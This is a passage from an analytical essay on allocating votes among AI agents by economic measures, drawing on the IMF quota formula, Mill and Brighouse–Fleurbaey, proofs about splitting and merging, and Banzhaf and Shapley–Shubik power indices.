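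Allocating votes by total wealth would not depend on one tradable token, but someone would have to find and value everything a member owned. Much of an agent's wealth may have no market price. If B's main asset is a model that it trained itself and has never offered for sale, B can claim almost any value for it. Two agents can also look richer by lending each other 100 units, because each gains an asset worth 100, unless the organisation subtracts their debts.

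Wealth builds up over time, so a measure based on it favours agents that have existed longest. A capable new agent without savings would have no vote.

### Income and output

Income reflects an agent's current activity better than wealth does. It is also easier to verify, because every sale has a buyer. If A claims to have sold 20 units of services to B, the organisation can ask B. This makes it easy to catch an agent that lies alone, but harder to catch two that collude.

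Suppose one owner controls two agents, and each sells the other the same report a hundred times for ten units. Each agent then has revenue of 1,000, although the same ten units of money just moved back and forth. Value added, which is an agent's sales minus what it buys from others to produce them, is a better measure here because it is zero for both agents.

Value added still depends on bookkeeping. If one agent buys a worthless report and records it as an investment, not as a running cost, the seller's value added goes up by the price of the report and the buyer's doesn't go down. To catch this, an auditor has to decide whether anyone needed the report.

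Both versions favour agents whose work sells for a high price. An agent that checks other agents' code for free has no measured output, however useful it is. An agent that halves its prices and sells the same amount loses half its revenue and therefore half its votes.

### Contributions and exposure

Contributions are the easiest of the five to verify, because the organisation only has to look at its own accounts. But members can still get their money back indirectly. If D pays in 50 units and then wins a 45-unit consulting contract for work that costs it nothing, it has bought 50 units' worth of votes for five. Contributions in kind are riskier, since someone has to put a price on donated software or computing time.

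If an organisation allocates votes by contribution without a limit, members can in effect buy control, which favours those with plenty of cash and a strong reason to want it. The organisation would also have to decide how long a payment counts. If payments count for ever, the founders may stay in charge long after they have stopped paying, but if payments lapse after a year, members have to pay again each year to keep their votes.

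Exposure best fits the idea that a decision belongs to those it affects. It can produce very different weights from those based on computing power. If A commits 4 of its 48 units to the common pool and E commits both of its units, A has 24 times E's computing power but only twice its exposure to decisions about the pool.

Nobody can observe a member's exposure directly, because it is the difference between what happens to the member if a proposal passes and what happens if it fails. It also changes from one proposal to the next. If an organisation asked members to estimate their own exposure, some would exaggerate it. Even a member with a visible stake may have arranged for somebody else to bear the loss, or may have placed a bet that pays if the organisation does badly. An organisation would therefore have to use a measurable proxy for exposure, as the International Monetary Fund has long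 done.

### How the International Monetary Fund measures a country

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial difficulty. Its way of weighting its 191 members is probably the most developed composite measure in use. The IMF assigns each member an amount of money called a quota. This report always calls that amount the "IMF quota" to distinguish it from a quota in voting theory, which is the total needed to pass a decision.

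The Diriyah Guiding Principles, issued by the IMF (2026), set out what a country's IMF quota is used for. The quota determines most of the country's votes and how much it must contribute to the Fund. It also guides how much the country can borrow and sets its share when the Fund issues special drawing rights (SDRs), the reserve asset in which the Fund keeps its accounts. Countries can lend the Fund extra money voluntarily, but the Principles tie votes to quotas and not to those loans, so a rich country can't raise its vote just by lending more.

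The IMF's *2020 Quota Data Update* (2021) gives the formula for a member's "calculated quota share", which members agreed in 2008:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total:

- GDP, the value of what the country produces, is a three-year average. Market exchange rates have a weight of 60% in it, and purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices, has 40%.
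- Openness is a five-year average of current payments into and out of the country, added together.
- Variability is how much the country's receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years.
- Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets that its authorities hold, averaged over 12 months.

The exponent of 0.95 narrows the differences between large and small members. The Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100%. GDP measures output, and reserves are a kind of wealth. Openness and variability stand in for exposure, since a country with large and unstable foreign payments is more likely to need a loan.

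The update, with data up to 2018, gives these percentages for five members. China's include Hong Kong and Macao.

| Country | GDP | Openness | Variability | Reserves | Calculated share | Actual IMF quota share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| China | 16.2 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 28.4 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| India | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Singapore | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
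| Ireland | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The four weighted variables for the United States add up to 16.4 percent, which compression and rescaling reduce to 14.9 percent. India's economy is about twelve times the size of Singapore's, but its calculated share is less than two and a half times as large, mostly because so much money crosses Singapore's borders.

Openness is the part most like the circular sales between two agents, because it adds payments in both directions without subtracting one from the other. Ireland's calculated share rose more than any other member's in that update, and openness contributed heavily to the gain. Many multinational companies route profits and royalties through Irish subsidiaries, which adds to the recorded payments even when little economic activity takes place in Ireland.

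Openness also depends on where borders are drawn. The 27 countries of the European Union had 17.5% of world GDP on the Fund's measure but 32.0% of openness, partly because trade between France and Germany counts as international, while trade between California and Texas doesn't. The Fund also calculates openness without trade inside currency unions such as the euro area, but it doesn't use that version in the formula.

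Variability has the most critics. In the IMF's *Quota Formula Review*, staff compared it with members' need for Fund resources. A G20 paper summarises the arguments for dropping it or reducing its weight: it is methodologically weak, predicts demand for loans poorly, makes calculated shares unstable, and tends to favour small and medium-sized open economies, mostly advanced ones. Variability also overlaps heavily with openness. Economists with decades of data on 189 countries couldn't agree on a proxy for exposure, so an organisation of AI agents is unlikely to find one quickly.

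Even output, the best understood of the variables, depends on statisticians' choices. The 2020 update used a new international survey of prices. With the same national accounts data, the new prices reduced emerging and developing countries' share of GDP at purchasing power parity from 62.5% to 59.8%, and their calculated quota share from 50.3% to 49.8%.

The largest gap in the table is between the IMF quota shares the formula gives and the shares countries actually have. China's actual share was less than half its calculated share, while the United States' was well above its own. The formula only guides negotiations, and members have to agree before any country's quota changes.

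### Basic votes and the American veto

Each IMF member country has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus "basic votes", which are the same number for every member. According to the IMF, a 2008 reform fixed the basic votes at 5.502% of all votes, so only a small share is allocated by head-count and the rest by quota.

Basic votes make a visible difference to poor countries. Ethiopia has an IMF quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 must be basic votes. They raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06% of IMF quotas to 0.09% of votes. The United States had 831,407 votes in 2017, so a basic allotment of that size is less than 0.2% of its total.

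The United States has 16.49% of the IMF's votes, the largest share of any member, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most day-to-day decisions, such as approving a loan programme, need 50% of the votes, but major policy decisions need 85%. The other members together have only 83.51%, so the United States can block a major policy decision alone. No other country is close to having a veto. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists Japan second with 6.16% and China third with 6.09%.

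Under an 85% requirement, the choice of measure would decide who had a veto. If IMF quotas had matched the calculated shares in the 2020 update, the United States would have had about 14.1% of the votes, too few to block a decision alone. If they had matched GDP shares without compression, the United States would have had about 20.1% and China 15.3%, enough for each to have a veto. Changing the formula also requires 85% of the voting power (Boston University, 2025), so the United States can block a change that would end its veto.

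Amending the Fund's founding articles also requires a head-count. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that one such amendment needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, 113 countries at the time, together holding 85% of the voting power. In December 2010, members approved the reform package containing the amendment, which took effect in January 2016, according to the IMF.

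The latest completed review, the sixteenth, raised IMF quotas by 50% but left voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. Governors approved the increase in December 2023. The United States had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). In May 2026, the IMF extended the deadline for members' consent to November 15, 2026 (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

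Members have agreed to develop a new formula, and the Diriyah Principles are meant to guide them through the seventeenth review. Under the Principles, shares should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy while protecting the poorest members and avoiding large changes for any one country in a single review. The Principles also note that members disagree on whether the 2008 formula still meets the Fund's own criteria. These include that the formula be simple, broadly acceptable, and possible to calculate from timely and widely available data.

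### Applying the formula to agents

An organisation of agents could copy some of this almost directly. Averaging each variable over time means that a brief burst of activity adds almost nothing to a member's total, though the averaging periods would have to be much shorter than 13 years. Using several variables limits how much a member gains by inflating any one of them. A member that doubles its share of a variable with a 5% weight, from 10% to 20%, adds only half a percentage point to its total before compression.

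The most useful feature of the IMF's quota system may be that it ties a country's votes to its financial obligations. A country that exaggerated its GDP to get more votes would also have to pay more. Agents could face the same trade-off if their dues rose with their measured size. A member would then gain by exaggerating only while an extra vote was worth more to it than the extra dues. The IMF's check is imperfect because a larger quota also helps a country to borrow more. An organisation that lent computing power to its members on the same basis would weaken the check in the same way.

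Logs of agents' activity could be more current than the IMF's data. In September 2025 the IMF (2025) published figures that ran only to 2023. Hanson thinks an em economy might double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, figures two years old would miss 24 doublings, or growth of more than 16-million-fold. An organisation could log agents' payments and computing use within seconds and recalculate votes weekly. It would have to choose how closely votes should follow those figures, because votes that change every week are easier to manipulate just before a decision.

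The features that help small countries are dangerous when members can split. Applying the IMF's exponent and basic votes to the five agents' computing power gives these percentages:

| Agent | In proportion to units | With the 0.95 exponent | With the exponent and basic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.3 |
| B | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| C | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
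| E | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

If A registers as 48 members with one unit each, its combined share rises from 45.3% to 53.9%. A gains because the exponent reduces small members' weight less than large members', and because it collects 48 of the 52 sets of basic votes. If A split into 13 equal parts, the exponent alone would give it a majority. Countries rarely split up to gain votes at the IMF, because dividing a country is extremely difficult and the other members can refuse to admit the pieces, whereas A might be able to split with almost no difficulty.

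Logs only partly solve the problem of circular trade. A complete record of payments would expose two agents that sell each other one report a hundred times, but a loop that runs through thirty accounts, with a different price at each step and some real business mixed in, would be harder to spot. The standard remedy in accounting is consolidation, which treats all the companies in a group as one and ignores what they sell to each other. The Fund's alternative measure of openness, which excludes trade inside currency unions, works similarly.

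To consolidate agents, the organisation has to know which of them belong together. A register of owners would settle the simple cases, but it wouldn't identify agents that have different legal owners and follow one developer's instructions or were trained to share a goal. Economic weighting avoids having to count members, but if the measure is based on transactions, the organisation has to know who controls each member.

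A small charge on every payment would help deter false revenue when ownership is unclear. With a 1% charge, a group would have to pay 10 units to add 1,000 units of false revenue. The charge also falls on honest trade, and how well it deters false revenue depends on how many votes those 1,000 units would bring.

Logs are least useful for measuring exposure. They could show how much of E's work is done on the organisation's machines and how much of its income comes from other members. These are better proxies for exposure than openness and variability, because they measure dependence on the organisation itself. But the organisation's records won't reveal whether an outsider has agreed to cover E's losses or has placed a bet on its behalf.

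## Arguments for and against economic weighting

Even a perfect measure of size wouldn't show that larger members should have more votes. The four main arguments for giving them more are that they have more at stake, that they pay more, that they will leave if smaller members keep outvoting them, and that only votes in proportion to size prevent members from gaining votes by splitting or merging.

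### Votes for members with more at stake

The argument from stake has two premises. Members should have a say in each decision in proportion to how much it affects them, and an organisation's decisions affect large members more. If both are true, large members should have more votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They treat one vote each as the special case in which everyone's stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election. The same principle explains why a town decides its own affairs, and why nobody else gets a vote on what a person may believe. One of their reasons is equal respect, since equal votes show little respect to people who have a great deal to lose but must obey a majority that hardly cares.

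Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if members' votes are weighted by how much each stands to gain or lose, and everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the greater total benefit wins any two-way vote. Suppose a proposal would benefit A, B and C by one unit each and harm D and E by four units each. Under the head-count rule it passes by three votes to two, despite a net loss of five units. If each member's votes equal the size of its gain or loss, the proposal fails by eight to three. The total can also give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. An organisation would have to recalculate the weights for every pair of options. It would need to know how much each member stood to gain or lose, but not which option each member favoured, so it would still have a reason to hold the vote.

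Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, appeal to the value of running one's own life to argue that votes should depend on how much a decision affects each voter. In their example, three voters face three decisions, each of which matters enormously to one voter and very little to the other two. With equal votes, each voter loses the decision that matters most to them by two to one. With weighted votes, each voter wins that decision.

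The premise that larger members have more at stake is questionable. In the example of the five-unit loss, votes in proportion to computing power would pass the harmful proposal by 93 to 7. E's 2 units may be all that keeps it running, in which case a charge of 2 units would end E but barely inconvenience A. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) argues more generally that someone with few resources has more at stake in a particular deal because they have less to fall back on. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by how well people's lives go, not by money. Angell and Huseby likewise see no necessary connection between the amount of money at stake and the strength of someone's interest. A billionaire could lose a large sum on one investment and still have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose a place essential to their way of life.

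How closely an agent's stake tracks its size depends on the decision and on how much each unit matters to the agent. Suppose the five agents vote on a levy, and each agent's share of the votes equals its share of the total loss. In the simplest model, a unit matters equally to every agent. In a more realistic model, a unit matters more to an agent that has few of them. Economists often measure such losses on a logarithmic scale, on which losing half of one's units is equally bad for every agent. The table shows the percentage of votes each agent would get.

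| Agent | 10% levy, units matter equally | 10% levy, logarithmic scale | One-unit levy, units matter equally | One-unit levy, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| C | 15.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.6 |
| D | 5.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| E | 2.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 66.6 |

The same principle can therefore support proportional votes, equal votes, or a two-thirds majority for the smallest member.

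Defenders of economic weighting can reply that members' stakes in some decisions do depend on their economic contributions. If members have pooled computing power and are choosing how to invest it, each one can lose roughly what it put in. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention shareholders' votes as an application of their principle that power should be proportional to stakes. This is a good reply, but it supports votes in proportion to what a member has in the pool, not to everything it owns.

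Size may also indicate how much a party has at stake when it reflects the number of beings affected. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* suggests that a populous country has more at stake in an international agreement than a small one because more people live there. If each of A's 48 instances had interests of its own, A would have a similar claim to extra votes. The claim would depend on the number of minds, so A would lose it by running one large mind on the same hardware.

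### Votes for members who pay

The argument from contribution is that whoever pays for a decision should control it, and large members pay the most. It rests mainly on the claim that people are careless with other people's money. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), held that only people who pay some tax should elect the assembly that sets taxes, because anyone else would have "every motive to be lavish and none to economise".

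The five agents could easily have this problem. Suppose they pay for projects in proportion to their computing power, and one project costs 20 units. It is worth 4 units each to C, D and E and nothing to A or B. C would pay 3 units, D 1 and E 0.4, so all three would gain more than they pay, and they can pass the project under the head-count rule. The organisation would then spend 20 units for benefits worth 12, with A and B paying 15.6 of the 20. If votes were proportional to payments, the project would fail by 78 to 22.

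Mill thought that paying some tax should qualify a person to vote, but not that paying twice as much should bring two votes, so his conclusion is too weak to support economic weighting. To keep the vote universal, he suggested a small direct tax on every adult, so that all voters would feel the cost of what they voted for. He also thought that anyone whom the state can force to pay, fight and obey has a right to be heard, yet he would have denied the vote to people living on poor relief. By analogy, an agent that ran on donated computing power would have no vote, however much the organisation's decisions affected it.

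A deeper objection to economic weighting is that earlier rules may have produced the wealth that now earns votes. Suppose the pool earns a surplus of 10 units, and members vote in proportion to their computing power on how to divide it. A proposes to give D one unit and keep nine. D agrees, since a proportional division would give it only half a unit, and the two win by 53 votes to 47. A now holds 57 of the 110 units, a majority without D. It can then say that it pays more than half the costs, but only because the earlier vote gave it most of the surplus.

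The best reply is that the organisation could require every surplus to go back to members in proportion to what they had put in, or give no votes for payments made out of its own grants. A could then no longer turn votes into units and units back into votes. But these rules wouldn't deal with inequalities that begin outside the organisation. An agent's first hardware comes from its developer or principal, so an organisation that gives votes for payments will tend to favour agents with rich backers.

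The argument works best for decisions about how to spend the members' payments. Paying most of the electricity bill doesn't obviously entitle A to decide whether the organisation expels E.

### Votes that keep large members from leaving

The argument from stability is that an organisation needs its large members, and they will leave or ignore its decisions if smaller members keep outvoting them. The organisation should therefore give its large members enough votes to make staying worthwhile. Without A and B, the five agents' pool would shrink from 100 units to 22.

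*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a similar problem in weighing different beings' preferences against each other. If everyone's preferences have equal weight, powerful agents with good alternatives to cooperating may not accept the result. The weights could instead reflect what the parties would agree to if they bargained. The paper warns that this approach comes "perilously close" to "might makes right" and doesn't help parties who want to look after vulnerable beings, however little bargaining power those beings have.

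The warning is about preferences, but it also applies to votes. If an agent gets more votes because it could hurt the organisation by leaving, another could claim more because it could hurt the organisation by attacking. Bostrom and Shulman note that, on some social-contract views, the interests of AIs that could greatly help or harm people might deserve extra weight. An organisation that followed this reasoning would give its members an incentive to become dangerous.

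The argument from stability also conflicts with the argument from stake. As *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* explains, when two parties depend on an agreement, the one with less at stake often has more bargaining power, because it can more easily do without a deal. An employer can usually manage without any one worker, but the worker may badly need the job. If votes follow bargaining power, they may go to the members whom the decisions affect least.

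A large member's ability to leave already gives it some protection. Suppose pooling raises the five agents' total output from 100 units to 110, and they share the gain in proportion to size. A gains 4.8 units from membership, so the others can take up to 4.8 units from it before it would do better alone. That limit holds even if A has no votes. E gains only 0.2 units, but if it can't run on its own, the others could take almost everything it has without driving it out.

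Supporters of economic weighting can accept all this and still say that a fair organisation without A and B may be worse for E than an unfair one with them. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar practical point, that a cooperative scheme seems more promising if it reflects the potential of powerful early AIs. This is a serious reason to make concessions, but it doesn't make them just or show that votes should be proportional to size. A needs only to be better off inside than outside. A limit on levies or a right to withdraw its hardware could achieve that without giving A any say over how the others live.

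### Why only proportional votes are neutral to splitting and merging

The argument from splitting is partly mathematical. Its first premise is that no member should be able to gain votes by changing how many members it registers as. The other is that only proportional votes meet this condition. The second premise is provable under these assumptions:

- A member's votes depend only on its size, and a larger member never has fewer votes than a smaller one.
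- Size is additive, so a member with 20 units can become two members whose sizes add up to 20, and they can merge again without loss.
- The organisation can't check who is behind a registration, so it can't prevent either move.

Let *f*(*x*) be the number of votes for a member of size *x*. If splitting must never gain votes, then *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) can't exceed *f*(*a* + *b*). If merging must never gain votes, *f*(*a* + *b*) can't exceed *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Both can hold only if

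*f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Applying this repeatedly shows that *n* members of size *x* have the same votes as one member of size *nx*, so *f*(*nx*) = *n* *f*(*x*). Now let *c* be the number of votes for one unit. If a member with one unit splits into *q* equal parts, each part must have *c*/*q* votes, and *p* of those parts together must have *cp*/*q*. The rule is therefore *f*(*x*) = *cx* for every size that is a fraction. Any other size, such as the square root of 2, lies between two fractions that can be as close together as one likes. Since votes never fall as size rises, *f*(*x*) lies between *c* times the smaller fraction and *c* times the larger, which leaves only *cx*. Votes must be proportional to size. (The constant *c* could be zero, but then nobody would have a vote.)

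Two papers on computer networks contain similar results. *On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols* (2020) studies networks whose computers vote to reach agreement. It proves that when the network takes a simple average of the opinions, only a linear rule is robust to both splitting and merging. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) studies how to divide payments, rather than votes, on a blockchain. Proportional shares again resist both splitting and merging, while shares based on square roots reward splitting and shares based on squares reward merging.

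Tolerating merging and preventing only splitting wouldn't help small members. For splitting to bring no gain, *f*(*nx*) must be at least *n* times *f*(*x*), so a member ten times as large must have at least ten times the votes. One such rule, which grants one vote for every full ten units, gives A four votes, B three, C one, and D and E none.

Other rules may soon give much the same results as proportional voting. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows this for DAOs in which members can divide their tokens among any number of blockchain accounts. As when every instance has a vote, a rich member can create many accounts, each large enough to carry votes, so its total vote grows at least in proportion to its wealth. A fixed cost for each account doesn't prevent this. Suppose the five agents adopt one vote per registered member, with a minimum size of one unit and a registration fee of a quarter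 of a unit. A can register 38 members, B 24, C 12, D 4 and E 1. A then has 38 of the 79 votes, or 48.1%, almost exactly its share of the computing power.

The proof doesn't show that proportional votes are fair. A rule can be impossible to cheat by splitting and still give A 24 times as many votes as E for no good reason. The proof also assumes that the organisation can't check identities. If it can verify principals or trace copies, votes no longer have to depend on size alone.

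Size is not always additive, either. Half of A's hardware may be too small to run A's model. Suppose a member loses 10% of its total size each time it splits in half, and votes equal size raised to some power *k*. Each half then has 45% of the original size, and splitting gains votes only if *k* is below about 0.87. At that exponent, A would have about 16 times as many votes as E, rather than 24 times. When splitting reduces total size, a voting rule can therefore favour small members without rewarding splits, but not by much unless the losses are large.

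These objections limit the argument but do not refute it, because identity checks will sometimes fail and software is often easy to divide. An organisation that departs from proportional votes needs some way to deter or detect splitting, and the further it departs, the more it relies on that.

### Mill's case for competence, not wealth

Wealth might also be a sign of good judgement. An agent that has earned a lot has presumably made some good choices, so perhaps it should have more influence over the organisation's decisions.

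Mill favoured extra votes for good judgement but rejected wealth as a way to identify it. When two people with a joint interest disagree, he argued, the opinion of the wiser one is worth more. He proposed giving everyone a voice and educated people two or more votes. But he called extra votes for property "entirely inadmissible", except as a temporary makeshift. Chance has too much to do with who gets rich, he wrote, and people would rightly resent the privilege, which would discredit plural voting altogether. The electoral system of his time let some people vote in two constituencies because of their means, and he would have kept that until there was a better test of education.

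Mill suggested university degrees, professional qualifications and skilled occupations as tests for extra votes, and wanted people to have practised an occupation for perhaps three years so that nobody took it up just for the votes. He also required that the poorest person be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, and that the favoured class never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. Allocating votes by computing power would fail both conditions, because E can't get more hardware by passing an examination, and A and B together have 78% of the votes.

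Modern theory supports weighting by competence in some cases. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, gives the example of a patient who must choose between two treatments and consults five doctors. Four are right 60% of the time, and the fifth, a specialist, is right 75% of the time. If the patient follows the majority, he gets the right treatment 73.4% of the time, which is worse than following the specialist alone. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless the other four all favor the other treatment, which gives 76.3%. In general, when voters share a goal and judge independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Mulligan doesn't argue that countries should adopt such a system and says he has no idea whether it would work better in practice.

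This formula gives little support to weighting votes by size. If E is right 60% of the time, A should get 24 times E's weight only if it makes about one mistake in 17,000 decisions. If all five agents are right 60% of the time, a majority vote with one vote per agent is right 68% of the time. Weighting votes in proportion to computing power lowers that to 64%, assuming the agents settle ties by tossing a coin.

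An organisation could test agents' competence more directly than Mill could test people's, for example by giving them all the same past decisions to judge, but whoever wrote the test would have considerable power. Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes, so the formula would greatly exaggerate the value of 48 instances that agree.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey object on a more basic ground that knowing more doesn't give someone a right to represent other people's interests. An expert who wants more influence can persuade the other voters. A skilled agent might predict perfectly what a levy would do to E and vote for it anyway.

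Extra votes for some members may not be necessary. *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule* (Bradley and Thompson, 2011) proposes giving every voter the same number of votes, say ten for a set of ten questions, to divide among the questions as they like. Voters who want the right answers would put their votes on the questions they know most about. In the paper's model, this does nearly as well as letting a small group of experts decide, provided voters know which questions they are best at. An organisation would still need to stop members from copying themselves to get more votes.

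### Political equality and members who can't leave

Political equality is the general argument against economic weighting and is also a reason for counting heads. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely regard giving equal weight to each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who based the idea on the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. The argument extends to AI agents only if they have comparable moral status or vote on behalf of people who do.

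Equal votes also help keep small members from being ignored. Mill observed that rulers must consider the wishes of people who can vote, but may choose whether to consider anyone else's, and are usually too busy to do so. Economic weighting can give everyone a vote and still make some votes worthless. If one member has 1,000 units and 999 others have one each, the large member wins every majority vote, even when all the others oppose it. It has no more reason to listen to them than if they had no votes.

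Mill thought that having a smaller voice was different from having none, and that only a fool would resent the extra influence of someone who understood a matter better. That may be true of modest differences based on ability. But he insisted that people with fewer votes must be able to understand why others had more and see that the reason was just, so he expected them to reject extra votes based on property.

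A common defence is that members accepted the voting rule when they joined and can leave if they dislike it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people often exaggerate how free such choices are. Workers may take bad jobs because they are poor, and they usually lose a lot by leaving. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that being able to leave is a good substitute for a vote only in large, anonymous groups where members don't need to express complicated interests. In smaller groups, a credible threat to leave can make members' votes and opinions more effective, but it doesn't replace them.

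Leaving an organisation could be harder for an AI agent than changing jobs is for a person. Its memory may be on the organisation's machines, its principal may forbid it to go, and there may be no other host willing to run it. If the organisation can delete an agent that tries to leave, the agent's continued membership is not evidence that it consents. An organisation that relies on consent to justify unequal votes should therefore make sure its smallest members can take their data with them and have somewhere else to run, because A's ability to leave easily doesn't show that E has agreed to anything.

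### Managing property and governing lives

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of organisation as one. Shareholders in a business company manage property they own jointly. Each can usually lose no more than they invested, and in a listed company they can sell their shares if they dislike a decision. A shareholder with a thousand times as many shares has roughly a thousand times as much money at risk. In such a company, the arguments from stake and contribution both support votes in proportion to shares.

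A government decides whom to imprison, whom to send to war and which laws everyone must obey. Someone a thousand times richer than another citizen doesn't have a thousand times as much at stake in those decisions, and most people can't easily leave the country. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes can therefore support equal votes in a national election and unequal votes at a shareholders' meeting.

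An organisation that is called a firm may govern people as well as manage property. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the capitalist firm among the places where current law does too little to protect democracy, because it governs its workers as well as managing its owners' property. An organisation of AI agents could have even more power over its members than a firm has over its workers. It might invest their pooled computing power, but also decide which agents to delete, who may read their memories and whether to retrain them with new goals. Economic weighting is reasonable for the investment decisions. If the agents have morally important interests, it is very hard to justify for the other decisions, some of which perhaps shouldn't go to a vote at all. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain rights such as freedom of thought by the principle that when only one person has a real stake in a decision,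 that person should make it.

An organisation could use economic weighting for budget decisions and head-counts for other decisions, but some budget decisions determine whether a member can keep running. If the organisation raises the rent on its hardware by two units, the change is small for A, but E can no longer run. Classifying decisions by subject would put the rent under economic weighting. It would be safer to classify them by their effects and require a head-count for any decision that could shut a member down or prevent it from leaving. Members shouldn't decide the classification by economically weighted vote, because the largest could then call every decision a budget matter.

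This division would limit the power of the largest members, but members could still gain votes in the head-counts by copying themselves. For decisions about members' lives, the organisation would have to find out which agents were really separate, which would be expensive and intrusive. It could avoid most of that expense for investment decisions, because proportional votes already remove the gain from splitting. If all its agents are proxies without interests of their own, it needs to ask the same questions about their principals: whether they can leave, and whether the organisation controls only their money or also something they can't do without.

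## How voting weight turns into power

Economic weighting determines how many votes each member casts, but not how often those votes change a result. Two commonly used indices measure that influence by counting the cases in which a member's vote is decisive.

### Counting swings

A coalition here is the set of members who vote for a proposal. A member has a *swing* in a coalition if the coalition reaches the quota with that member's votes and falls short without them. For example, A and D together have 53 votes, and each has a swing because neither can reach the quota of 51 alone.

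Five agents can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. The table lists the 15 that reach 51 votes and shows which agents have a swing in each. The last column shows which agents have a swing when the quota is 67, about two thirds.

| Coalition | Votes | Swings at a quota of 51 | Swings at a quota of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 78 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 63 | A, C | (loses) |
| A, D | 53 | A, D | (loses) |
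| A, B, C | 93 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 83 | A | A, B |
| A, B, E | 80 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 68 | A | A, C, D |
| A, C, E | 65 | A, C | (loses) |
| A, D, E | 55 | A, D | (loses) |
| A, B, C, D | 98 | A | A |
| A, B, C, E | 95 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 70 | A | A, C, D |
| B, C, D, E | 52 | B, C, D, E | (loses) |
| All five | 100 | nobody | A |

At a quota of 51, A has 13 swings, B, C and D have 3 each, and E has 1, which makes 23 in all. The *Banzhaf index* is a member's share of all the swings. If *η*(*i*) is the number of swings that member *i* has, and there are *n* members, then

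*β*(*i*) = *η*(*i*) / (*η*(1) + *η*(2) + … + *η*(*n*)).

A therefore has 13/23 of the power, or 57%, with 48% of the votes. B, C and D each have 13% of the power, and E has 4%. B has six times as many votes as D, but its 25 extra votes give it no more power, because replacing B with D never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

Dividing a member's swings by 2^(*n* − 1), the number of ways the other members can vote, gives the chance that its vote is decisive. For A that is 13/16, or 81%. This is a real probability only if the other members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no.

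According to *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024), Penrose introduced the measure in 1946, but it was largely unknown until Banzhaf defended it in 1965. *Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2012) reproduces one of Banzhaf's examples, in which five representatives have 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, in line with their districts' populations. The representative with 4 votes has seven times as much power as any of the others, and the one with 2 votes has no more power than those with 1.

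### Counting orders

In the *Shapley–Shubik index*, members instead join a coalition one at a time in random order. The member whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is *pivotal*. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

Five members can join in 120 orders. If *k* members are already in the coalition when member *i* joins, those *k* could have arrived in *k*! orders and the remaining *n* − *k* − 1 can follow in (*n* − *k* − 1)! orders. The index therefore adds up the same swings as before, but with different weights:

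*φ*(*i*) = the sum, over all of *i*'s swings, of *k*!(*n* − *k* − 1)!/*n*!.

At a quota of 51, A has three swings with one other member already present, six with two and four with three, which account for 18, 24 and 24 orders respectively. A is therefore pivotal in 66 of the 120 orders, or 55%. B, C and D are each pivotal in 16 orders, and E in 6.

The two indices nearly agree here, but they diverge as the quota rises.

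### Why the quota matters as much as the weights

The table gives each agent's percentage of the power at three quotas. The weights are the same throughout.

| Agent | Votes | Banzhaf, 51 | Shapley–Shubik, 51 | Banzhaf, 67 | Shapley–Shubik, 67 | Either index, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 20.0 |
| B | 30 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| C | 15 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
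| D | 5 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| E | 2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

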